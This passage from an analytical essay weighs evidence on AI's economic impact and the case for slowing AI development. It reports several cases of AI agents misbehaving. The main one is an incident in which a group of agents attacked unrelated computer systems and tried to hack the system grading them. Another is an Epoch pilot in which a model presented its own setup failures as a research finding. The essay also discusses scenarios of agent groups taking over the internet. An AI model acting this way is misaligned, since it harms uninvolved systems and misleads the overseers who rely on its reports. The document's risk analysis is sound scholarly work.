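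Narayanan and Kapoor would expect these numbers, but the numbers don't show that organisations are the cause. AI may simply not be good enough yet to work without supervision. The cause matters a lot for timelines, because better models won't help much if organisations aren't using the good AI they already have. But if employers are waiting for AI they can trust with a whole task, its effects could grow quickly once it reaches that standard.

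Epoch AI tested this second explanation on its own staff's work. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models met 65% of the requirements for tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, a model gave the AI systems it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the systems.

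Epoch had also dropped one task from the test, making basic charts, because a model could now usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. Epoch already partly automates this step in its daily work. A small research group that studies AI will adopt it faster than a hospital would, but in at least this case, the models' ability was the bottleneck, and adoption followed almost immediately once they improved. Epoch is still waiting for models that can do the rest of its work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither of these newer models met the standard for employees.

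### Is the gap on open-ended work growing?

Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence is an experiment that all three worked on. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and extra computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

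The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders scored their two papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their AI budgets unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on.

The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one paper with a different model and software, and saw nearly all the same failures. The harder problem is that grading two papers at one point in time can show a gap but not that it is growing. The models are also older than the best ones available in December.

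*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is better evidence about the trend, and it suggests the opposite. It collects 240 freelance projects in fields including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. No program can grade most of this work, so human evaluators compare an AI agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of projects.

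By July 2026 the best score was 16.1%. In November it reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). If the odds of success rose by the same factor over another year, the score would be about 95%.

Part of the improvement came from how evaluators set up the agents. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese article on the July results, explains that a second AI now inspected the work like a demanding client and sent it back for corrections. The leading agent could also spend up to $150 per project, not far below the $200 a person typically charged. This fits Erdil's expectation that AI will lose much of its cost advantage on complicated work.

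The index also leaves out much of what makes jobs difficult. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, projects that required working with other people, and work whose results take time to appear. Every project came with a brief and all the necessary files, so someone had already decided what needed doing. The analyst Hinchcliffe (2026) points out in *The Looming Labor Cliff* that the score is therefore not a share of jobs. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls the newest Claude model "almost" AGI, but only for tasks done on a computer, and notes that using a computer is only part of most jobs.

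Even so, a 16-fold rise in thirteen months makes it hard to believe that the gap is growing across open-ended work in general. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that AI is quickly learning to carry out projects that someone else has defined but is still poor at deciding what is worth doing.

### Could AI remove the bottlenecks?

Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign a factory, AI able to do all remote work could plan a company's reorganisation, rewrite its software, train its staff and prepare its applications to regulators. It could do this for thousands of companies at once. New companies could also use AI workers from the start and take customers from those that were slow to change. In the software example, AI that did the other 64% of the work would remove the limit on releases.

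This is the main reason to doubt that AI will spread as slowly as earlier technologies did. The argument is strong when the bottleneck is skilled work nobody has had time to do, but much weaker when someone has to build a power station, wait to see whether patients recover, or give permission.

Waiting doesn't always make change gradual, though. Suppose clinical trials take seven years whatever AI does. If AI provides a thousand promising drugs in one year, patients will see little difference for seven years and then get many new drugs at once. Delays in getting permission are harder to predict. Voters, courts and professional bodies can refuse it for a long time, but they may grant it if other countries are visibly getting richer or healthier.

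Erdil can accept nearly all of this, because he already expects explosive growth once AI has automated most work. He disagrees about how soon AI will be able to do that. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of decades is more vulnerable, since much of the delay they describe comes from people having to learn and reorganise. This seems unlikely to take decades if AI could do all remote work, but several years seems quite plausible. Even if AI reached that level at the end of 2027, the earliest date in the revenue table, a delay of just over two years would put economic transformation after December 2029.

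### Danger and economic size

Most of the economic figures, including business adoption, output per hour and software releases, help estimate when AI will have large economic effects but are of little use for predicting when it will become dangerous. A laboratory can use AI to build better AI without having any customers, and a criminal can use it to break into a bank without a regulator's approval.

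Narayanan and Kapoor would disagree, because they think AI progress itself depends on adoption. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts their view with *AI 2027*, in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation. According to Narayanan, AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. If so, slow adoption would delay dangerous AI too. That is plausible for skills such as running a hospital, but much less so for hacking or AI research, which AI can practise inside a data centre.

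The rejected research papers are better evidence about how dangerous AI could become than the productivity statistics are. An agent that can't tell when its research has failed is unlikely to run an AI laboratory, so the failures that Kirgis and colleagues found are evidence against very rapid self-improvement, at least with the models they tested. The Remote Labor Index is relevant to both danger and economic impact. Animation and product design aren't dangerous skills, but the ability to finish a long project without help is useful for almost anything.

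Revenue affects both dates because it helps pay for chips. If AI revenue slowed as sharply as internet revenue did after 2000, companies would have less money for training and experiments, and dangerous abilities would probably arrive later too.

Erdil estimates that Nvidia's chips at the end of 2024 could have run about four million AI workers, if each needed as much computing power as a human brain. That is far too few to do the world's remote work, but many times the number of people who do AI research.

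## How could slower development reduce risk?

Slowing AI development reduces risk only if people use the extra time to make AI safer. The argument for doing it has four premises:

- Safety work takes calendar time. Researchers have to build a model, watch how it behaves, work out what went wrong and test a fix, and extra money speeds this up only so much.
- AI is becoming more capable faster than people are learning to understand and control it.
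- A catastrophe could be irreversible, so people might not get a second attempt.
- People would use the extra time well enough to make a catastrophe less likely.

Somebody who rejects any of these claims can reject the argument. Companies wouldn't need more time if they could keep control of their models however fast they developed them, and more safety research wouldn't help if the research were making no progress.

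Wrongly building superhuman AI would be a worse mistake than wrongly holding back, because it is harder to reverse. If people hold back and the AI would have been safe, they can still build it later. Aguirre (2023) points out in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* that if they build it and it turns out to be dangerous, they are very unlikely to be able to go back. But waiting isn't completely reversible either, because people who die in the meantime never get the benefits.

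### How the argument developed

For years, most people who feared that AI could cause human extinction tried to make it safe and gave little thought to slowing it. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, called this an error. People around her had spent a decade and a half trying to design a godlike, perfectly good AI, yet they dismissed persuading others not to build dangerous AI as too ambitious. She wanted them to judge both projects by the same standard. She tentatively concluded that the first guess about whether to slow some AI research should be a strong "probably", and that the idea deserved serious thought before anyone ruled it out.

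Grace used "slowing down" to mean anything from reducing funding for AI in general to halting one category of research until people were confident it was safe. She listed valuable technologies that people had already held back over safety or ethics, including nuclear power, human cloning and genetically modified food. These examples show that restraint is possible, but they are weaker evidence that it would work for AI, because more companies and governments are competing to build AI than ever competed to clone people.

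Grace also noticed that people tend to treat a limited effect as no effect, such as when they conclude that delaying AI is pointless because nobody can delay it forever. The value of a two-year delay depends on what people can achieve in that time, which could be a lot or very little.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing only for himself, developed the argument in an essay on what he calls capability restraint. He thinks human safety researchers are too scarce and too slow, so he wants AI to do much of the work of aligning its successors, but it still matters how long the AI has to do it. He also writes that people who oppose restraint, but admit that humanity might need it to survive in some realistic scenarios, are in effect saying "our plan is to die" in those scenarios.

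This argument supports being able to slow down, which Carlsmith calls "building the brakes", more strongly than it supports slowing down today. Someone can support building the brakes while thinking that current models are safe enough. Carlsmith accepts that real-world restraint can do more harm than good, even when a significant risk of losing control remains. His argument also does not establish how much safer each extra year would make AI.

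### Why Amodei changed his mind

When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because he couldn't see what anyone would do with the time. Models at the time couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception, cheating or hacking, so researchers had few examples of the behaviour they most needed to understand. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do behave in these ways, and he now considers them a "gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

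Mowshowitz wrote in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei's January 2026 essay essentially affirmed his commitment to racing because others would go ahead regardless. By September, Amodei was arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly.

He gives two reasons for the change. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, a large group of AI agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the group tried to hack the system grading its performance.

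Nobody was hurt in the OpenAI incident, and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei worries about what a more capable group would do if it were no better aligned. He thinks that within six to twelve months, such a group might be able to take over the entire internet by infecting computers and controlling them remotely, which could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He doesn't accept that OpenAI was uniquely careless, because less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

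The incident is good evidence that companies are already deploying agents they can't reliably control. It is weaker evidence for Amodei's forecast, which assumes that capabilities will grow quickly while alignment hardly improves. The incident might prompt companies to fix some of its causes. More time for testing would have given OpenAI a better chance of finding the problem first, but the incident doesn't show that a slower pace would have prevented the attack.

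Amodei wants time for governments and the public as well as for researchers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. AI went from barely being able to program to writing most of the leading AI companies' code in about four years, and a legislature can easily spend that long on one law.

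Amodei also has a financial interest in the outcome. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. A slowdown could help it stay ahead. That is a good reason for someone other than Amodei to set the limits, but it doesn't affect whether safety researchers need more time. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, which compete with Anthropic, responded favourably to his proposal.

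### A year or two, or many years?

Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to improve alignment. In his November essay, he says that the right choices can make AI's risks "very small". He argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully people build AI, and isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll.

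Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The group doesn't believe anyone is a year or two away from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, even taking into account AI companies' plans to use AI for safety research, which it considers nebulous.

Some of this disagreement may be about the goal. A couple of years could be enough to "greatly reduce" the risk but not to reach "high confidence", which is a higher standard. Suppose, for illustration, that launching superintelligence today would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe. If safety work cuts the remaining risk by 22% a year, two years of delay would bring it down to 12%, but getting it to 1% would take twelve years. To reach 1% in two years, safety work would have to cut the risk by 78% a year.

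Nobody has measured the real rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland's "many years" is also a judgement, but it is the safer assumption for anyone deciding how much time to ask for, since a plan can finish early if it needs only two years but will fail if it needs ten and gets two.

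AI could make safety research much faster, and a year of delay would then allow far more of it than it does now. One reason to doubt that this will happen soon is that designing evaluations is a large part of safety work, and METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. If AI continues to speed up capabilities research before safety research, the gap between the two will widen, and slowing down will become more valuable.

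### A simple model of delay

A small model shows how much depends on the rate at which time buys safety. All of its numbers are illustrative:

```
S = e^(−0.005d) × (1 − 0.2 × e^(−kd))
```

S is humanity's chance of survival, and d is the number of years people delay launching superintelligence. Launching immediately carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, which safety work reduces at a rate k. While people wait, other catastrophes, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, add a risk of 0.5% a year. The model assumes that a safe superintelligence would end these other dangers. Without that assumption, waiting would have no downside in this model, and people should wait indefinitely.

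An extra year of delay is worthwhile as long as it removes more launch risk than it adds in other risks. The gain shrinks as AI gets safer, while the cost stays about the same. Survival is most likely when people launch at the point where the two are equal:

```
best delay = (1 ÷ k) × ln(0.2 × (k + 0.005) ÷ 0.005)
```

If this comes to zero or less, people should launch immediately.

| k | Fall in launch risk each year | Best delay | Launch risk by then | Chance of survival |
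|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 3.7 years | 0.5% | 98% |
| 0.25 | 22% | 9.3 years | 2% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 14.4 years | 5% | 89% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 15.8 years | 9% | 84% |
| 0.02 | 2% | None | 20% | 80% |

At k = 0.25, the best delay is about nine years. At k = 0.02, the first year of waiting removes about 0.4 percentage points of launch risk and adds about 0.4 points of other risks, so there is no reason to wait. The best delay is also fairly short when safety progress is very fast, because the work is soon finished. It is longest at intermediate rates, when progress is slow but still fast enough to justify waiting.

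The length of a delay is therefore a poor guide to how much waiting helps. At k = 0.05, people should wait almost sixteen years, but this raises their chance of survival by only four percentage points, whereas at k = 1, waiting less than four years raises it by eighteen points.

Much of the benefit comes early. At k = 0.25, launching immediately gives an 80% chance of survival. Waiting one year raises this to 84%, two years to 87% and nine years to 94%. Amodei's two years would provide about half of the possible gain. Waiting too long also does fairly little harm at this rate, since a twenty-year delay still gives a 90% chance, and any delay shorter than about 45 years is better than none.

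The best delay also depends on the starting risk. With k still at 0.25, it is just under four years if launching today would carry a 5% risk, and thirteen years if it would carry a 50% risk. Two people who agree on how fast safety research is improving could therefore want very different delays if one thinks current methods are nearly good enough and the other thinks they are hopeless.

An earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), also weighs the risk of launching superintelligence against the risk of waiting without it. Binder was surprised by how easily a launch risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. In the table, too, even people who care only about survival should accept some launch risk, because other dangers accumulate while they try to remove the last of it.

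The model includes only the effects of delay on safety research and the risk of other catastrophes. A slowdown could also let a less careful rival catch up, or let chips accumulate and cause a sudden jump when the slowdown ends. Either could make the launch riskier, which would have the same effect as lowering k, possibly below zero.

### The cost of delayed benefits

People care about more than survival. One of Grace's examples of restraint shows how harmful caution can be. The US drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though strep A killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. An earlier vaccine might not have worked, but the ban prevented researchers from testing one in people.

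Superintelligence might prevent far more deaths than any vaccine. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Amodei feels this loss personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

The model can include these deaths by assuming that a safe superintelligence would quickly end nearly all of them. Then 1.25% of the people alive today die during each year of delay, 0.75% from ordinary causes and 0.5% from other catastrophes. At k = 0.25, the best delay falls from about nine years to just under six, and people should launch at a risk of nearly 5% instead of 2%. At k = 0.1, the best delay falls from fourteen years to six. Waiting is now worthwhile only if safety work cuts the risk by more than 5% a year.

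This calculation treats the death of 1% of the population as equivalent to a 1% chance of human extinction. The economist Charles Jones makes the same assumption in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) and acknowledges that many people instinctively reject it. Extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing. If someone considers extinction ten times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive, the best delay goes back up to almost nine years.

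People who think only of themselves would prefer different delays depending on their age and health. At k = 0.25, the best delay is about five months for someone with a 5% chance of dying each year and almost nine years for a healthy 20-year-old. Bostrom also concludes that shorter delays are better for the old and the sick, and adds that people with hard lives have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. But many of these people have children or grandchildren, which would make them more willing to wait.

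People would lose much less from a delay if they could get most of the benefits without superintelligence. Aguirre thinks safer, more limited systems can provide nearly all the benefits people really want. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials. But trials would also delay treatments invented by a superintelligence, unless it made trials unnecessary. If limited AI could prevent half of all ordinary deaths, the best delay at k = 0.25 would be about seven years.

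### How much risk is worth taking?

Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster economic growth. In his simpler model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. Under these assumptions, people should keep using AI until their lives have become too valuable to risk for more growth.

How long people should use the AI depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as they get richer. If every doubling of income improves life by the same amount, they should use it for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value fast enough that it can improve life only up to a limit, they should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% chance. If the AI carries a 2% annual risk of extinction, they should never use it under either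 assumption.

In Jones's other model, AI poses a single risk of extinction at launch and can extend people's lives. The table shows the highest risk that people should accept under this model. A higher number in the first column means that extra consumption loses its value faster.

| Rate at which extra consumption loses value | AI raises growth to 10% a year | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
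| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 5% | 29% |
| 3 | 2% | 27% |

Longer life makes such a large difference because people who are already rich gain little from more money but a lot from more years. If AI didn't extend life, even infinite consumption would justify only a 7% risk at a value of 2. On these assumptions, economic growth is a poor reason to rush towards superintelligence, but curing diseases could be a very good one.

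These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. Jones says it may be best to wait until people can lower the risk, but he leaves this out of his model. A 20% risk could be below the limit and still be foolish to take if two years of work would reduce it to 12%. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) added pauses and safety progress to Jones's model. According to a correction in August 2025, an error in the code had hidden some of the best answers, and people should pause in some cases.

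### Waiting to learn

In the delay model, time is useful because researchers make AI safer. Time can also let people find out whether AI is dangerous at all. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) studies an economy that can adopt a new technology sector by sector. The technology may have a hidden danger, and if a disaster reveals it, some sectors already using the technology won't be able to stop.

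Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that a technology is dangerous. Suppose people start out thinking there is a 20% chance that it is, and that a real danger would have a 10% chance of coming to light each year. After ten years without a disaster, their estimate should fall to about 8%. They should therefore adopt the technology slowly at first, and in more sectors as they become confident that it is safe.

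Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster growth in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. If the harm from a disaster is large and increases with the technology's power, faster growth means more damage in sectors that can't stop using it. Faster growth also makes future benefits so large that a short delay hardly reduces the total. Private companies tend to adopt too quickly because they suffer only part of the harm. One remedy is to ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until people have learned more.

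This model fits some uses of AI better than others. A government could let AI write advertisements before letting it run power stations, and learn from the experience. But if an AI company lost control of a system during development, keeping it out of power stations might not help. The model also assumes that people can recover from a disaster and that they learn equally fast no matter how few sectors use the technology. Neither assumption is safe for superintelligence. Its dangers might appear only at a level of capability that nobody has reached, in which case years of safe experience with weaker systems would be falsely reassuring.

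### Bostrom's case for a late pause

Bostrom's paper, which addresses timing most directly, compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. If people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, launching immediately raises their life expectancy even at a 96% risk of killing everyone. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

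As in Jones's model, the choice here is between now and never. When Bostrom adds the option to wait, the best delays are shorter than in the simple model above. With a 20% starting risk, the best delay is about 3.3 years for k = 0.25 and again zero for k = 0.02.

His delays are shorter mainly because he assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which would leave people 40 more years on average if their risk of dying didn't rise with age. The real rate is less than a third of this, because most people alive today will die decades from now, when they are old, so his paper exaggerates how many would die during a short delay. Using 0.75% in his formula raises the best delay to about eight years, or somewhat less after allowing for people getting older while they wait.

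More importantly, Bostrom lets the rate of safety progress change over time. Before superintelligence exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once it exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their research. He expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, people should therefore follow what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth": develop superintelligence quickly, then pause for months or a few years before putting it into general use.

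This is close to Amodei's 2023 objection to a pause, which was that researchers would learn little because the models were too unlike the dangerous ones. He now wants to slow down before superintelligence exists because he thinks today's models are similar enough to learn from. If he is right, a year of safety work now could be nearly as valuable as a year later. If superintelligence works very differently from today's models, Bostrom has the better argument for saving the time until the end of development.

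Bostrom also considers what people should do if they don't know how risky the system is. They can keep testing it, launching sooner if it passes and working on it for longer if it fails. In his model, such tests are good at identifying a clearly terrible system but usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. The tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to hold back a system that fails.

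His analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people who are already alive. In a preface to the online version, he says he had planned to analyse extinction risk from an impersonal perspective too, but set it aside to keep the paper from getting even longer. Including future generations would favour longer delays for as long as safety work continued to reduce the risk.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom recommends a pause in many scenarios and says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. But when he lets people choose both how quickly to develop superintelligence and how long to pause, he often finds that they should reach it sooner than they otherwise would.

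Hurrying towards superintelligence makes sense only if somebody can pause development once it exists. Bostrom thinks the simplest way to pause is for the leading developer to do so for as long as its lead lasts, but he estimates that any lead is currently a few months, which is shorter than many of the pauses he recommends.

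## How could slowing down fail or do harm?

In the delay model, waiting does harm only because people keep dying and other catastrophes can still happen in the meantime. Many critics think a slowdown could also make AI more dangerous, for example by making progress more sudden or by helping less careful developers get ahead. Several of these critics are as worried about losing control of AI as supporters of a slowdown are.

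### A jump when the limits end

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, gave one reason to be sceptical of slowing AI down, which is that it would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over. People would go on making chips and improving algorithms, so an AI that appeared later would have more of both to exploit. This is the overhang objection, that unused potential builds up during a restriction and causes a jump in AI capabilities when the restriction ends or somebody breaks it.

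Nora Belrose (2023) warned in *AI pause will likely backfire* that AI could advance suddenly when a pause ends. Most proposals at the time would have limited training but not chip development, partly because games and science use the same chips. The computing power a dollar buys had doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021, a rate that multiplies it by 16 in ten years. If governments lifted a ban all at once, companies could immediately use all the improvement made during it. Belrose thinks almost all the catastrophic risk comes from such sudden progress, because people can't test and correct one generation of AI before the next arrives.

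The size of the jump depends heavily on whether the restriction covers chips. Suppose governments ban larger training runs for three years. Before the ban, AI companies' computing power was tripling every year, as Kwa estimates, and better algorithms were halving the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, an estimate cited in Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. The table multiplies the two effects to show how much more powerful the largest training run could be when the ban ended. In two rows, algorithms improve at a third of their usual speed, on the assumption that researchers can't run large experiments.

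| During the three-year ban | Growth in chips | Gain from algorithms | Jump at the end | Equivalent in normal progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms advance as usual | 27 times | 23 times | About 610 times | 3 years |
| Chips advance as usual, algorithms slow down | 27 times | 2.8 times | 76 times | 2 years |
| Chip stocks frozen, algorithms advance as usual | None | 23 times | 23 times | 1.5 years |
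| Chip stocks frozen, algorithms slow down | None | 2.8 times | 2.8 times | 6 months |

Even in the worst row, the jump only takes AI to where it would have been without a ban, so this kind of overhang doesn't bring dangerous AI any sooner. The harm is that three years of progress happen in the few months it takes to train a model, and nobody gets to study the models in between. Governments could avoid this by raising the limit in steps, but Belrose expects the politics of ending a ban to be too chaotic for a careful schedule.

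In 2023 Paul Christiano made an argument about overhang that doesn't depend on a ban. He thought faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later, because people use up the easy improvements sooner. He found it very plausible that making AI look a year more advanced would shorten timelines by only half a year, since expanding investment and training new researchers would still take time.

A year of slowdown now would delay the most dangerous systems by only half a year, because the final stretch before they arrive would be half a year shorter. Christiano considered time in that stretch much more valuable for safety work than time now. If a year then is worth two years now, the slowdown gains nothing. If it is worth three, the slowdown does harm, because it adds one year of early work and removes late work worth a year and a half of early work. Christiano still thought faster progress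 had probably been harmful on balance since about GPT-3, a language model released in 2020.

The AI safety company Conjecture had already disputed this kind of reasoning in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), which argues that there is no clear difference between using up an overhang and discovering a new capability. For example, for a few years hardly anyone outside a small circle around the text game *AI Dungeon* knew that models do better when they reason step by step. This ignorance slowed AI down until the trick became widely known and companies trained models to use it, which made them significantly more capable.

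Conjecture makes a good case against using overhang as a reason to push AI forward, but it doesn't show that a ban would end smoothly if companies kept accumulating chips. Christiano's half-year figure is also only a guess. A researcher at AI Impacts, where Grace works, told Christiano that preliminary data on AI and other technologies showed no tendency for progress to slow after a large advance. If that is right, slowing AI by a year now would delay the end point by a full year.

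The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* that AI depends on the momentum of investment, so a pause would probably cause an "AI winter" that is hard to end. This and the overhang objection can't both be fully true, because investors who abandon AI won't pay for a stockpile of chips. A ban on training alone seems more likely to produce the stockpile because, as Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* points out, companies could keep running their existing models and customers would keep paying for them.

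### Losing ground to rivals

A slowdown affects only the people who comply with it. Shah feared that public pressure would limit companies that have safety teams, but not companies that dismiss the danger and say they are just building tools. Belrose expected the researchers who care least about safety to work for laboratories in countries without a pause, remotely if necessary.

In public debate the rival is usually China. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) argues that the company's plan would help China. Bauschard, a writer on AI and education, had examined the same fear more sceptically. Amodei shares some of Leavy's concern. He wants to pace AI development in a way that preserves the United States' lead, and says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

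The best evidence that slowing down could fail is how quickly a rival could catch up. Carlsmith calculates that if a leading developer paused and algorithms kept improving at their recent rate, a rogue project with a tenth of the developer's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a pause, though automated research could speed them up again. Lifland thinks safety work needs many years, far longer than the US lead over China.

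A company that stops alone today also gives up the chance to use a lead for safety later. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, argues that if a global pause proves impossible, the companies that take alignment seriously should get as far ahead as they can. They could then stop together just short of superintelligence and use their lead to do safety research with the help of very advanced AI.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) replies that a company can pause on condition that others follow. It would stop its capabilities research, move those staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody joined it. The company would risk only part of its lead. Irving admits that this requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom do.

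Racing may not preserve the lead either, because US progress also helps China. Chinese developers can copy published methods and train their models on American models' answers. They could also steal the American models. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) reports that in July a cybersecurity startup broke into OpenAI by taking over two employees' accounts. A government's hackers could presumably do more. If they stole an AI able to do all of a laboratory's research, the American lead would disappear just when the laboratory most needed it for safety.

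This is a strong reason to fix security before going faster. But the lead would still be worth something after a theft, because running a stolen model takes chips. A thief with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only a tenth as many copies. The argument also supports a pause only until the laboratories are secure.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds Amodei's claim about the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh them, he sees no reason to assume the United States would still control it.

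### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner described AI in roughly these terms in 2024, when he argued that any arms control agreement around superintelligence would be extremely unstable. Carlsmith thinks this framing can make cooperation look harder than it is.

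The tables below use invented values for four outcomes. A surviving world that your country leads is worth 100 to you, one that neither country dominates is worth 80, one that your rival leads is worth 60, and extinction is worth 0. Your rival has the same values with the roles reversed. Each country thinks its own AI would be slightly safer than the other's. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. Each cell lists your expected value first, then your rival's.

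In the low-risk case, you expect a 5% chance of extinction if you build superintelligence first, 6% if your rival does, and 1% if you both go slowly.

| Low risk | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You go slowly** | 79, 79 | 56, 95 |
| **You race** | 95, 56 | 76, 76 |

Two rivals choosing whether to race or go slowly face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, scoring 95 instead of 79 if the other goes slowly and 76 instead of 56 if the other races. But if both race, each scores 76, which is less than the 79 each would score if both went slowly.

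The high-risk case uses Carlsmith's illustrative risks of 50%, 60% and 10%.

| High risk | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You go slowly** | 72, 72 | 24, 50 |
| **You race** | 50, 24 | 37, 37 |

A country should still race if its rival does, but it now does worse by racing if its rival goes slowly. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. The situation is stable if both countries go slowly or if both race, so the outcome depends on what each expects of the other. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 37% likely to do the same. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race to superintelligence a "trust dilemma" for similar reasons.

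*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, works out the risk of extinction at which one game turns into the other:

```
threshold = W ÷ (W + D)
```

W is how much better winning is than a world where nobody builds superintelligence, and D is how much worse extinction is than that world. If D is nine times W, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the risk of extinction exceeds 10%. Critics who say cooperation needs a risk well above 50% are assuming that W is at least as large as D. In the tables, where D is four times W, the threshold is a little over 20%.

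This makes cooperation possible but doesn't make it likely. Each government's choice depends on how large it believes the risk to be. If your rival believes the low-risk table, it will race whatever you do, and racing is then your better choice too, even if you are right to believe the high-risk one. Some people may also think a world led by their rival would be as bad as extinction. If a rival-led world is worth 0 and a world that neither side dominates is worth 50, racing is still the better choice at Carlsmith's higher risks, by 50 to 45.

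Expectations of a race can also be self-fulfilling, since a government that assumes its rival will race has a reason to race first. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about timelines, but Patel reports that both think the situation is serious enough to need a proper plan. Patel concludes that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a treaty.

### Would researchers have anything to do?

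Belrose also argued that a pause would damage the safety research it was supposed to help. Researchers learn by testing ideas on models, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. A pause in 2023 would have limited them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought people could already align pretty well.

Belrose's evidence was the period before GPT-3, when researchers had no general-purpose model to study. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy and occasionally ran toy experiments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which led much of the theoretical work, has since admitted that its efforts failed. She expected that a pause would bring back those conditions and that plausible but false ideas would become accepted because nobody could test them.

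When Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause in AI development in September 2026, Patel replied "Pause to do what?" and argued that pausing could increase the risk of an AI takeover, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026).

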